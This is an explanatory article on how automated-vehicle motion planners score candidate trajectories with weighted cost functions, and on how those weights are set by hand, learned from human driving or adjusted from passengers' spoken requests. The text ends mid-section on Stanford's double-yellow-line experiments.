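# Cost functions in automated driving planners and the limits of explicit value weights

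## How a planner turns predicted outcomes into a number

In an automated vehicle, software does part or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) supply data about the surroundings, and a route-finder like the one in a phone chooses the streets. The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's motion for the next few seconds, including how fast to go, where in the lane to drive, and whether to pull out around an obstacle or stop behind it. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point.

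Most choices of trajectory involve a trade-off. Giving a cyclist more room may put a wheel over the lane marking, and braking more gently means braking earlier. Engineers commonly resolve these conflicts with a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate trajectory a single number, where lower is better. Some planners use a reward, utility or score instead, which works the same way except that higher is better. The numbers inside the formula are value judgements, whether or not the engineer thought of them that way, because they set the trade-offs between delay, discomfort, law-breaking and danger.

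Some systems don't use a cost formula while driving. They learn to copy human drivers and map sensor data straight to a plan. In *QuAD*, which presents a planner from the self-driving company Waabi, Biswas, Casas and colleagues (2024) object that such systems tend to be brittle in situations the human drivers never encountered, and that their decisions are hard to explain. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) presents a planner that is trained end to end, from sensor data to driving, but still assigns costs to candidate futures.

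### The planning cycle

*Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (Elsner, 2018) divides planning into three levels, which are finding a route, selecting a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and finding the best trajectory for that manoeuvre. The planner computes a new trajectory in every cycle of sensing, planning and execution, and it uses the cost function mainly at this level.

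PDM-Closed, a very simple planner, illustrates the whole planning cycle. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built it for nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, and described it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The cycle starts with perception, which establishes where the vehicle is, where the lanes run and what else is on the road. The simulator gives PDM-Closed this information without error, but a real car has to work it out from sensor data. The planner then predicts traffic by assuming that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction for eight seconds. This assumption is crude, but good enough for PDM-Closed to outscore the learned planners in the same comparison at simulated driving.

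PDM-Closed then generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three lateral positions (the lane centre and one metre to either side). Dauner and colleagues used several speeds because any single one made the car aggressive in some scenes or too slow in others. The planner simulates how the car would move along each candidate over four seconds, scores the result for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and selects the candidate with the highest score. If the car is still predicted to hit something within two seconds on that trajectory, the planner makes an emergency stop instead.

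The vehicle drives only the beginning of the winning trajectory, because the next planning cycle produces a new one. *LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021), a planner from Uber's former self-driving unit, replans at each new lidar sweep, which arrives every 100 milliseconds in its set-up.

Fifteen candidates is a small set. Medina-Lee, Artuñedo and colleagues (2021), in *Merit-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Scenarios*, create 650 per cycle. *Waypoints Matter* (2026) uses a budget of 4,000 over a 60-metre stretch, and Cui and colleagues combine each of about 240 opening moves with about 260 continuations. The size and spread of the set affect more than smoothness, because a cost function can only rank the candidates the generator gives it. A one-metre offset will not get a car around a van that blocks its lane, so a planner limited to PDM-Closed's candidates would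 stay behind the van whatever value its designers placed on the passengers' time.

### The weighted sum

The usual cost function is a weighted sum. For a trajectory τ,

J(τ) = w₁·f₁(τ) + w₂·f₂(τ) + … + wₙ·fₙ(τ)

Each f is a cost term, such as delay or time spent over a lane line. Each w is a weight, the number that multiplies a cost term before the planner adds the terms up. The planner computes the total, J, for every candidate and drives the one with the smallest J.

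*CommonRoad* (Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger), a public collection of test problems for planners, lists popular cost terms and specifies their units. The first five rows below follow its definitions. The last two represent terms that most road planners need in some form.

| Cost term | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | time taken to reach the goal | s |
| Acceleration | acceleration squared, added up over time | m²/s³ |
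| Jerk | rate of change of acceleration, squared, added up over time | m²/s⁵ |
| Progress | gap between desired and actual speed, squared, added up over time | m²/s |
| Lane keeping | distance from the lane centre, squared, added up over time | m²·s |
| Rule violation | time over a lane line or above the speed limit | s |
| Collision | probability of hitting something | none |

A planner can't add seconds to probabilities, so the purpose of the weights is to convert both into a common unit of cost. For example, one weight sets the cost per second and another sets the cost per collision.

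The shape of a term also matters. The comfort rows, for example, use squares. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second and braking at 1 m/s² for four seconds reduce speed by the same amount, but the first adds 16 to the cost and the second adds 4. Squaring therefore penalizes one hard jolt more than a long mild one, which seems right for most passengers, though Elsner found few studies that had tested such assumptions on people. Other designs use a threshold, such as the jerk limit of 8.37 m/s³ in the comfort term of *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026).

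Collision terms vary more. Biswas and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that an object will occupy any given point on the road at any moment in the next five seconds. Their collision cost takes the highest probability inside the car's own outline at each time step and accumulates it along the trajectory, so an early collision adds more to the total than a late one. As they describe it, the measure is the same for a lorry and a motorcyclist. Rule terms can also be simple. Medina-Lee and colleagues score lane invasion by how far the car strays beyond the edge of its lane, and the score stops rising at three metres.

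Althoff and colleagues note that most published work leaves out the weights. The sets they do print disagree widely. In one, which they adapted from an earlier planner, the weight on lane keeping is 100 times the weight on acceleration. In the set they chose for their own demonstration, it is one fiftieth of the weight on acceleration. The ratio of two weights is the trade-off rate, which is how much of one thing the planner gives up for a unit of another. This rate differs by a factor of 5,000 between the two sets. Part of the gap arises because the demonstration was a lane change. The car started a whole lane away from the line it was meant to follow, and a heavy penalty on that distance would have pulled it across abruptly. Still, a reader who knew only that both planners "balance comfort and lane keeping" would know very little about how either one drives.

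### A car behind a stopped van

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead, on a road with a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. The car can wait or pass. The planner predicts that waiting will delay the car by 60 seconds. It predicts that passing will delay the car by 5 seconds, put it on the wrong side of the line for 4 seconds and carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. The weights, invented for this example, are 1 per second of delay, 10 per second over the line and 1,000,000 per collision.

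| | Waiting | Passing, line at 10 per second | Passing, line at 12 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Time over the line | 0 | 40 | 48 |
| Collision | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 55 | 63 |

With a penalty of 10 per second over the line, passing has the lower total cost, so the car breaks the rule. With a penalty of 12, it waits. The decision switches at 11.25, even though the road, the van and the traffic are the same. It is just as sensitive to the collision estimate. With the penalty at 10, raising the estimated chance of a collision from 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000 makes the two options equal, and only a very good prediction system could tell those two chances apart.

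Multiplying every weight by seven raises the totals to 420 for waiting and 385 for passing, and the car still passes. Multiplication by a positive constant never changes which of two sums is smaller, so only the ratios between weights matter. Lubashevsky, Wagner and Mahnke note in *Towards the fundamentals of car following theory* that a cost function describing a human driver's preferences describes them equally well after multiplication by any positive number. A designer can therefore fix one weight at 1, as the van example does with delay, and express all the others in that unit.

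Read that way, the weights make one second over the solid line equivalent to 10 seconds of delay, and one collision equivalent to 1,000,000 seconds of delay, or about 11.6 days. Few people would endorse that figure, though they might find it hard to name a better one. Over 100,000 encounters, passing every time would save about 64 days of waiting in total and cause one collision on average.

Leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero. Without the line term, the cost of passing falls from 55 to 15, so the car crosses solid lines whenever doing so saves more than a few seconds. The example also leaves out effects such as the alarm of an oncoming driver or the noise of hard acceleration in a quiet street, so the planner treats two trajectories that differ only in those respects as equal. A related term sometimes partly compensates for a missing one. Elsner describes a planner for a converted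 golf cart that had no term for sideways force or jerk and relied on a penalty for sharply curved paths, which may be good enough at about 20 km/h.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that varying the reward weights made only a minor difference to performance on a set of hard simulated scenes, while removing whole terms, above all progress, noticeably reduced it. This seems to conflict with the van example, but both are probably right. In many scenes one candidate beats the rest under any sensible weights. The weights decide the outcome in the minority of scenes where two candidates score closely, and an overall score gives little information about those.

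Medina-Lee and colleagues ran the same simulated roundabout five times with different priorities, including comfort, safety and utility (speed and short paths). When utility had the highest priority, the car arrived about four seconds earlier than in the other runs but cut into neighbouring lanes. Raising one weight commonly changes other aspects of the driving as well. In the golf-cart experiments, more weight on staying near the lane centre brought the vehicle closer to obstacles, and more weight on clearance moved it away from the centre.

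### When the future is uncertain

The collision entry in the table is already an average: a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss of 1,000,000 counts as 10. That product of probability and harm is what engineers call risk. The general version applies to the whole cost. If the prediction system offers K possible futures Y₁ to Yₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the expected cost of a trajectory is

E[J(τ)] = p₁·J(τ, Y₁) + p₂·J(τ, Y₂) + … + pₖ·J(τ, Yₖ)

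and the planner picks the trajectory for which this is lowest. Cui and colleagues describe this as the approach of most planning frameworks. Delay works the same way as collision. If the van is equally likely to leave in 10 seconds or in 110, the expected wait is 60 seconds and the decision does not change.

Instead of averaging, a planner can judge each trajectory by the worst future it might meet. Passing the van then has a cost of 1,000,045, because the worst future includes the collision, so the car never passes. Cui and colleagues reject pure worst-case planning because the car would brake hard for the remote possibility that somebody swerves across its lane. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* warns that weighting futures by probability, by contrast, can underplay the unlikely, dangerous ones.

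Both works settle on contingency planning, which combines worst-case and average costs. The car's opening move has to be acceptable in every plausible future, so the planner judges it by the worst case. Later moves can wait for more information, so the planner costs a separate continuation for each future and averages the results. Cui and colleagues tested this in simulation on scenes chosen for their difficulty. The contingency planner collided in 7.9 per cent of runs, against 12.8 per cent for an expected-cost planner using the same predictions, and it also got further along its route. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* also found the mixture best on all its measures, while worst-case costing over the full horizon did not reduce collisions. *CoPlanner* (2025) splits the plan the same way but gives every generated future equal weight in the average.

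So designers also have to choose how the planner handles uncertainty, separately from the weights. Two planners with identical weights can treat the van differently because one averages over the possible outcomes and the other plans for the worst one.

### Constraints and rankings

With weighted terms, a planner can accept a worse result on one term if the others improve enough. A hard constraint rules out such trades, because a trajectory must meet it to be considered at all, whatever its cost. In the formulation of Althoff and colleagues, the car's outline must stay within free space at every moment, and speed limits or other traffic rules can be added as further constraints. Some designers write a constraint as a cost. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) assigns an infinite penalty when the predicted outlines of two vehicles overlap,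 alongside ordinary weighted terms for clearance and jerk, so no improvement in the other terms can offset an overlap.

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, is a ranking in which a less important rule counts only when all more important rules are tied. If staying behind the solid line outranks avoiding delay, the car waits behind the van however long it takes, just as it would if the line were a hard constraint. The two methods differ when every available trajectory breaks the rule, for example because the car is already across the line when the van's door opens. A hard constraint then rejects every trajectory and leaves the planner with none to choose, while strict priority still returns the one that breaks the rule least. The company nuTonomy formalized this idea in its "rulebooks".

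When outcomes are uncertain, replacing a weight with a constraint usually still leaves the designer with a difficult number to choose. No trajectory in traffic has a collision probability of exactly zero, so a usable safety constraint has to specify how much probability is acceptable. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, includes a "user-specified risk tolerance" between 0 and 1 for this purpose. Passing the van is allowed at a tolerance of 1 in 50,000 but not at 1 in 200,000. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) combines speed and comfort in a weighted sum and keeps a separate safety cost under a limit, which someone also has to choose. Unlike a weight, the limit can't be exceeded however much time that would save. But a pure constraint doesn't favor a safer trajectory over a riskier one if both are below the limit.

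Other designs keep weights but change how the terms combine. Medina-Lee and colleagues multiply their four scores instead of adding them, so a very comfortable trajectory that leaves a dangerously short gap to the vehicle in front scores near zero, whereas in a sum its comfort could offset the short gap.

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, point out that a weighted sum may be unable to select some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Take three trajectories whose costs for delay and discomfort are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). With equal weights of one half, the totals are 5, 5 and 6, so the compromise loses. Shifting the weights either way lowers the total for one of the extremes, so no positive weights select the compromise. Wilde and colleagues propose minimising the largest weighted term instead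 of the sum, which selects (6, 6) with equal weights. A designer who wants the car to be moderately quick and moderately smooth may therefore fail to find suitable weights for a sum because none exist.

### Where the numbers come from

Each of these designs needs numbers or rankings. Engineers can set them by trial and error until the driving looks right, or infer them from people. Baidu's open-source Apollo software has used both methods. Biswas and colleagues adjust their weights until an expert driver's trajectory has a lower cost than the alternatives. But Cui and colleagues could not learn weights for their contingency planner from demonstrations, because a recording shows only what the expert did in the one future that happened, not the plans held ready for other futures. They instead used weights learned for an expected-cost planner.

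A more recent approach lets passengers adjust the weights by describing the ride they want. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model reads a request in ordinary words and sets each of the planner's weights to a whole number from 0 to 10. The model is also prompted to explain the change in plain terms, without mentioning weights or costs. A passenger can therefore ask for a brisker ride without knowing what a cost function is. Other road users, such as a cyclist alongside the car, have no say in the weights, though their safety may depend on them.

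An engineer, an expert driver and a passenger would probably assign different weights to crossing the solid line. A driver from another country might choose yet another weight, or say that it depends on who is coming the other way. This leaves open who can supply such numbers and whether they can be written down at all.

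## Baidu Apollo: weights set by hand and weights learned from drivers

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, publishes the code of Apollo, its automated driving platform, so outsiders can inspect a weighted planner that has been used on real roads. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the planner's cost functions term by term. By May 2018, dozens of Apollo vehicles had driven about 68,000 km in 3,380 hours using the planner. Their average speed was about 20 km/h, so most of the driving was probably in slow city traffic.

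The planner finds the best trajectory it can for each available lane, then compares the lanes by cost and safety rules. Within a lane, it first chooses a path and then a speed at each point along it. It describes the car's position by s, the distance along the lane, and l, the sideways distance from a reference line. A path is a function l = f(s), and a speed profile is a function S(t), the distance covered by time t. Choosing the path and speed separately takes much less computation than checking every combination. With 100 paths and 100 speed profiles, the planner needs about 200 evaluations per obstacle instead of 10,000.

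### The path stage

The planner lays rows of points across the road ahead, out to at least 200 metres or eight seconds of driving, and connects points in neighbouring rows with smooth curves. It then searches for the chain of curves with the lowest total cost:

C_path = C_smooth + C_obstacle + C_guidance

The smoothness term is itself a weighted sum:

C_smooth = w₁∫f′(s)² ds + w₂∫f″(s)² ds + w₃∫f‴(s)² ds

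Here f′ reflects the angle between the car and the lane, f″ how sharply the path bends, and f‴ how quickly the bend changes. The guidance term, ∫(f(s) − g(s))² ds, penalises distance from the line g that the car would follow on an empty road, usually the lane centre. Points off the road get a large extra penalty.

The obstacle term depends on the gap d between the outlines of the car and the obstacle. With D for the gap at which the cost begins and d₀ for a safety buffer, it has three parts:

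- for d > D, the cost is 0;
- for d between d₀ and D, the cost rises as the gap shrinks;
- for d < d₀, the cost is C_collision, a number large enough to mark the path as unusable.

This formula has no term for the type of obstacle. A parked lorry and a cyclist at the same distance receive the same cost unless engineers give them different values of D, which Fan and colleagues describe as negotiable from one scenario to another.

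The search produces a rough path, and a second pass smooths it. The cost function in the second pass has four weights, three for smoothness and one for staying near the rough path. The second pass also requires the car's corners to stay inside the corridor that the rough path established. Obstacles are therefore a hard constraint in this pass, with no term in the cost function, whereas in the search they added to the cost.

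### The speed stage

With the path fixed, the planner repeats the procedure for speed. The rough search minimises

C_speed = w₁∫h(S′ − V_ref) dt + w₂∫(S″)² dt + w₃∫(S‴)² dt + w₄·C_obstacle(S)

The first term penalises departures from a reference speed V_ref, and the function h lets designers penalise driving too fast differently from driving too slowly. The second and third terms penalise acceleration and jerk, and the last term depends on the car's distance from every obstacle. A smoothing pass again follows, with three weights and fixed limits on speed, acceleration, braking and jerk.

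The two stages then correct each other. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a car and an oncoming obstacle are each moving at 10 m/s and would meet 40 metres ahead, so the path stage moves the car aside at that point. The speed stage slows the car to 5 m/s for the tight spot. The slower car covers less ground before the two meet, so the path stage shifts the sideways movement to 30 metres, and the speed stage can let the car accelerate again by the 40-metre mark.

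This result looks sensible, but the design is odd because, within a lane, no single formula sets how many seconds of delay the planner accepts for an extra half-metre of room beside a cyclist. The path cost has no term for delay, and the speed stage cannot move the car sideways. The trade-off results only from applying two formulas in turn, so an engineer who wanted to change it would have to adjust several weights and see what happened. The four formulas contain 14 weights, not counting D, d₀, C_collision and the shape of h. Fan and colleagues print the weights as symbols, without values, and refer readers to the code.

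### How traffic rules enter

Fan and colleagues call traffic regulations "a non-negotiable hard constraint", but they treat decisions to yield, overtake or steer around something as negotiable. The planner attaches the rules to each lane before it searches for a trajectory in that lane. If the rules include a solid centre line, the car in the earlier example has to stay behind the van.

In practice, strict limits and weighted costs are not fully separate. The speed limit is both a fixed upper bound and part of V_ref, where exceeding the reference adds to the cost. In their conclusion, the designers name "safety vs. passability" as a critical issue, because a strict rule, such as pausing a lane change whenever a vehicle is behind, makes the car safer but less able to make progress. Choosing which rules to make strict is therefore also a trade-off, though no weight in the formulas represents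 it.

### Tuning by hand

*Automatic Tuning of Autonomous Vehicle Cost Functions Based on Human Driving Data* (Kazemi, Panikulam and colleagues, 2018), a patent application from Uber, describes how engineers traditionally set the weights. They design the cost function, guess plausible weights, run a simulation, test the car, adjust the weights and repeat the tests until the car drives as they want. This is tedious even with a few terms. A real planner may have hundreds, and changing one weight then upsets the balance among the others.

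The application proposed an alternative to hand tuning, so the applicants had reason to describe hand tuning unfavourably, but engineers at Baidu made the same complaint. Neither description includes a criterion for stopping. The loop ends when the behaviour looks right to the people running it, in the scenes they happened to test.

Setting the weights includes explicitly ranking what matters. In one of the application's examples, one cost rises as the car nears a lane boundary and another rises as it nears a pedestrian, and the weights make approaching the pedestrian worse. Hardly anyone would object to that order, but it is harder to decide how much worse it should be, and intuition about driving doesn't provide a number.

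### How much the weights matter

Imprecise tuning would matter less if moderate changes in the weights made little difference. In an early study, *Sensitivity analysis of an optimization-based trajectory planner for autonomous vehicles*, Hardy, Campbell and colleagues (2008) examined how planner weights affected a vehicle's performance. They used simulations built from logs of the National Qualifying Event, the qualifying round for a race of driverless cars called the Urban Challenge.

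In a more recent study, *Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Said, Talj and colleagues concluded that the planner they tested is robust to changes in its weights. They drew 50 random sets of five weights and ran each through the same simulated scenes. The weights covered smoothness, staying near the lane centre, consistency with the previous plan, and safety in the forward and sideways directions. All 50 versions overtook a moving vehicle and slalomed around two stationary obstacles only 15 metres apart. In the hardest scene, which included a tight gap and oncoming traffic, 46 of the 50 finished. The four that failed all had a weight above 30 per cent on the lane centre and below 10 per cent on sideways safety, so the car stayed near the lane centre where it should have moved over. After the researchers narrowed the permitted ranges, every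 version finished.

Said and colleagues also cite an opposite result from 2017, when Mouhagir, Talj and co-workers found that a planner was very sensitive to its weights and that some combinations were unsuitable for real-time use. That planner built its candidates from a different family of curves, and Said and colleagues suggest that the shape of the candidates affects how much the tuning matters.

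That explanation is plausible, but there are at least two others. First, the robust planner discards most of the dangerous options before it uses the weights to choose among the rest. It sorts candidates by whether an obstacle blocks them, and if none is usable, it brakes hard along the one with the longest free distance. Second, the researchers had used preliminary simulations to set the starting ranges for the 50 weight sets, and they reported that the planner did not produce reasonable trajectories outside those ranges.

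Whether a planner counts as robust also depends on the outcome measured. Almost every version reached the end of the course, but they drove it differently. In the slalom, versions with more than about 12 per cent on smoothness or 13 per cent on consistency swerved late, with sideways acceleration above 4 m/s². Other weights changed how early the car pulled out to overtake and how long it took to return. Such a planner would be rated robust if only completed runs were counted, but a passenger or the driver it overtook might disagree.

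Said and colleagues also rescale every cost term to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates available at that moment. This makes the units comparable, but the penalty a weight imposes then depends on the range of candidates. Their lane-centre term, for example, is the square of the sideways offset. If the candidates reach at most 1 metre from the centre, an offset of 1 metre scores 1. If they reach 4 metres, the same offset scores 1/16, so the same weight penalises it one-sixteenth as much. The trade-offs between terms therefore change with the candidates, and copying the weights to another planner would not copy the judgement behind them.

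### Learning the weights from drivers

The main alternative to tuning by hand is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost or reward function from examples of behaviour. It starts with recorded driving and looks for weights that would make that driving the lowest-cost option, whereas ordinary planning starts with the weights and works out how to drive.

Designers first choose the features, which are the cost terms without their weights. They then record people driving and, for each recorded situation, generate other trajectories the car could have taken. Finally, they adjust the weights until the human's trajectory has a lower cost than the alternatives. The best-known methods for adjusting the weights use different criteria for a good fit.

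Maximum-margin fitting requires the human's trajectory to be cheaper than the planner's by some distance:

J(τ_human) + margin ≤ J(τ_planner)

In the procedure that Kazemi and colleagues describe, the software replays the log of a human-driven trip through the planner as if the car were driving itself. It uses the current weights to compute the cost of the planner's plan and of what the human did. The planner's plan should have the higher cost, by a margin that grows as the two plans differ more. If it doesn't, the software changes the weights to reduce the shortfall, and it repeats this over many pairs of plans.

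In the van example, waiting cost 60 and passing cost 55 with the original weights. Suppose a model driver waited and the margin is 5, so passing must now cost at least 5 more than waiting. Raising the line weight from 10 to 12.5 per second, doubling the collision weight to 2,000,000, or cutting the delay weight from 1 to about 0.8 would each achieve this. The one recording therefore fits a driver who respects the line, a driver who fears a crash and a driver who is in no hurry. Only recordings of other situations can distinguish them, such as one where the line is broken but the risk is the same.

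Maximum-entropy fitting allows for people being inconsistent. It turns costs into probabilities:

P(τᵢ) = exp(−J(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−J(τⱼ))

Lower-cost trajectories are more likely, but none is impossible. The fit then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change which trajectory a planner chooses, but it does change the predicted probabilities, because the overall scale expresses how reliably drivers take the lower-cost option. If passing the van has a cost of 55 and the alternative 60, the formula predicts that 99.3 per cent of drivers would pass. With every weight divided by five, the planner would still pass, but the predicted share of drivers falls to 73 per cent.

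The direction of each adjustment follows from differentiating the logarithm of that probability. For the weight wₖ on feature fₖ and a demonstration τ*, the slope is

(average of fₖ over all candidates, each counted by its probability) − fₖ(τ*)

The fitting procedure raises the jerk weight when the current weights predict more jerk than the human produced, and lowers it when they predict less. The weights stop changing when predictions and demonstrations agree on average for every feature.

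In *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020), Xu, Ding and colleagues object that trajectories can match on average features and still differ. For example, a lane change to the left and one to the right can have the same speed and jerk. The team instead chooses the weights that minimise the expected distance between the planner's trajectory and the human's in the same situation. Their data came from 13 laps of Beijing's Fourth Ring Road and contained 270 lane changes and 143 stretches of following another car.

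Baidu's engineers also took up the approach. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system that automatically collects and labels driving data and fits Apollo's reward function to it offline, using a ranking-based form of inverse reinforcement learning. They tested the tuned planner in simulation and on public roads and reported good performance.

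### Learned weights against hand-tuned ones

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) directly compares hand-tuned weights with learned ones. It used recordings published by Waymo, a self-driving company, with 10,564 situations for learning the weights and 2,246 for testing. In each situation, the planner generated 10 to 30 candidates, predicted how other road users would respond to each one, and scored the results on seven features: speed relative to the limit, acceleration, jerk, sideways acceleration, time gap to the vehicle ahead, distance to vehicles alongside, and predicted collisions. Only the weights changed between tests: one set was tuned by an expert, one was learned with a maximum-margin method, and one with a maximum-entropy method.

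With either set of learned weights, the planner selected trajectories significantly closer to the recorded ones than it did with the expert's weights, and maximum entropy was slightly ahead of maximum margin. With maximum-entropy weights, the closest of the planner's three top-ranked trajectories was on average 2.78 metres from the recorded car's position after five seconds. A conventional rule-based driver model was 7.59 metres off, though it was scored on a single trajectory rather than the best of three. In about 30 per cent of scenes, none of the planner's top three matched the recorded choice.

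The comparison favours the learned weights by construction, because they were fitted to match recorded driving and the expert may have been aiming at something else. The test was also open-loop, meaning the car never carried out the plan, so nobody could see whether it would have led to trouble two seconds later. Still, the result fits the complaints about hand tuning. Good drivers may be poor at stating how much jerk they would accept for a longer gap.

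Some error remained even when Huang and colleagues gave the planner the true future movements of everyone else. They attributed this partly to the coarse set of candidates and partly to the weighted sum, which they think cannot fully reflect how a human driver evaluates costs.

### What learning leaves to the designer

Learning weights from drivers means engineers don't have to invent the numbers, which is useful for everyday trade-offs with plenty of examples, but they still have to choose which features to weight. A feature that nobody included has a weight of zero however the drivers behaved. In the planner of Huang and colleagues, the terms for the time gap and sideways distance apply to vehicles, and the collision term counts an overlap with a pedestrian the same as an overlap with a lorry. If every driver in the data had given cyclists two extra metres, these features could not have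 represented it. Xu and colleagues made their function more flexible by adding powers of each term with separate weights, but these are powers of terms they had already chosen.

Learning weights from drivers also requires someone to choose which drivers to copy. Kazemi and colleagues propose selecting "gold-standard" trips by automatic scores for harsh braking and jerks, by passengers' feedback, or by the driver's reputation. Each criterion reflects a view of good driving. A smoothness score, for instance, favours a driver who rolls gently past a waiting pedestrian over one who brakes to let her cross. Huang and colleagues used only the tracks of Waymo's own data-gathering cars, which they said contain no aggressive or unsafe driving. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that they judged what driving was acceptable before learning the weights, and that the "human-like" weights describe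 one company's vehicles.

#### The missing collisions

Demonstrations provide the least information about the collision weight, which has the most moral significance. Good drivers almost never crash, so the collision feature of a demonstration is nearly always zero. When it is zero, the second term in the slope formula above vanishes, and the first cannot be negative. The fit can therefore only raise the collision weight, in smaller and smaller steps, and the data provide no stopping point.

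A driver might always choose a safe trajectory with a delay cost of 5 over a quicker one that would certainly end in a collision. The maximum-entropy formula gives the safe choice a probability of 99.3 per cent with a collision weight of 10, and above 99.9999 per cent with a weight of 20. Raising the weight to 1,000,000 improves the fit by less than one part in a million, so the recordings can't be used to distinguish 20 from 1,000,000. But at a delay cost of 1 per second, a planner with a weight of 20 would accept a 1 in 20 chance of a crash to save just over a second, while one with a weight of 1,000,000 would accept only about a 1 in a million chance.

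In practice, the fitting procedure determines the value. Huang and colleagues, for example, add a small penalty on large weights and stop after 500 steps, both ordinary choices for keeping a fit stable. Prediction errors can also lower the weight. If the software wrongly forecasts a collision on a path that a human drove safely, the human appears to have accepted a collision, and the fit reduces the weight to match. Near misses and the gaps that drivers leave carry some information about how drivers handle ordinary risk, and features such as time gap use it, but the data don't support extrapolating from ordinary risk to a weight for deaths.

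#### Customs and bad habits

The Uber application presents local adaptation as an advantage. The same procedure could make a car drive like the residents of Pittsburgh or Phoenix, or in a sporty or cautious style. This answers part of the worry that one set of weights can't suit every place, because engineers can copy a local custom without putting it into words.

However, fitting weights to driving data can't distinguish a local custom from a bad habit. If drivers in a city wave each other through at narrow points, the learned weights may capture some of that. If they also follow too closely, the weights will capture that too, as a low cost for short gaps. Designers can screen out a bad habit only if they first decide that it is bad. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both generate candidate trajectories that end at or below the speed limit, so the planner can't learn to settle at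 an illegal speed, no matter how many local drivers do. A similar filter for tailgating would require someone to set a minimum gap by hand.

Data selection can have a similar effect unintentionally. Xu and colleagues kept car-following samples only where the vehicle ahead was within 40 metres, presumably to ensure the driver was reacting to it. At the ring road's top design speed of 80 km/h, that is a gap of at most 1.8 seconds, so the sample excluded drivers who preferred more room at that speed.

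### Weights set by request

A newer approach sets weights from what people say they want instead of inferring them from how they drive. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* uses a language model to turn a passenger's request into whole-number weights. Along with the request, the model receives the current weights, a description of the scene, a plain explanation of each cost term and a few rules. One rule is that strong acceleration calls for more weight on speed and less on gentle pedal use. The planner adopts the new weights only after the passenger agrees to the model's description of the change.

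To get the final weights, the software divides each whole number by the average of the set and multiplies the result by a baseline that an expert tuned by hand. The baseline is 100 for collision risk and 2.2 for speed, so a request only adjusts relative weights that engineers have already set. A further penalty, which the language model cannot change, applies when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 5 per cent. That limit is loose compared with the chances near 1 in 100,000 in the van example, and below it the planner's choice depends on the adjustable weights.

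The researchers tested eight requests in a simulated merge into slow traffic, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and two scene descriptions on a motorway ramp. Some of the resulting values were:

| Request or description | Speed | Gentle acceleration | Collision risk | Target speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Feeling better, drive normally | 7 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
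| Very late, please be quick | 9 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Put safety before progress | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Safely merged, road ahead clear | 7 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The weights move in the expected directions. The trade-off rate between collision risk and speed varies by a factor of almost five across these rows, from 8 against 3 to 5 against 9. The late passenger's earlier message, "I am running late", set speed to 7 and collision risk to 6. The more urgent request in the table moved speed to 9 and collision risk to 5. In another version of that exchange, the model set speed to 8 and collision risk to 5, and replied that the car would still keep an eye on safety. The passenger approved this reply, which was not false but didn't convey how much the balance had moved.

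The driving changed much less than the weights. Average speed ranged from 3.14 to 3.53 m/s across the eight requests, and the merge always took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds, because the surrounding traffic set the pace. The paper reports that requests for comfort lowered acceleration and steering rates, but its measurements don't support this. Acceleration and steering rates were slightly higher for the dizzy passenger than in the normal ride (0.25 against 0.22 m/s² for acceleration), and "Be conservative" produced as much acceleration as the most urgent request. Differences this small may be noise, but the measurements give little evidence that the dizzy passenger got the ride she asked for.

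In the ramp tests, the description that put safety first led the car to yield to an uncooperative vehicle, merge late and then drive slowly. The description of a clear road led to a collision because the researchers applied it before the car had merged, when the statement that there was no immediate risk was false. Switching from the first description to the second after the merge gave a safe and brisk manoeuvre. Yet the weights in the collision differed from those for "drive normally" only in the weight on gentle acceleration, which was 3 instead of 5. A passenger could have approved a nearly identical set of weights in the slower merge and seen nothing wrong with it.

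## Stanford's test car: traffic law as a cost or as a constraint

At Stanford University, doctoral student Sarah Thornton, her supervisor Chris Gerdes and their colleagues ran a version of the van example with a real car. The car approached an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, the American marking that forbids overtaking. They changed how the software treated the line and observed whether and how the car got past. Thornton reported the experiments in her thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018).

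### The steering controller

The car used model predictive control. Its software used a model of how the car responds to steering, and searched for the series of steering commands with the lowest total cost over a short stretch ahead. Like other planners, it carried out only the first command before recalculating. The three objectives of Thornton's controller were following a path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law.

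Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a cost function for the first objective:

J = C₁·Σ e(i)² + C₂·Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

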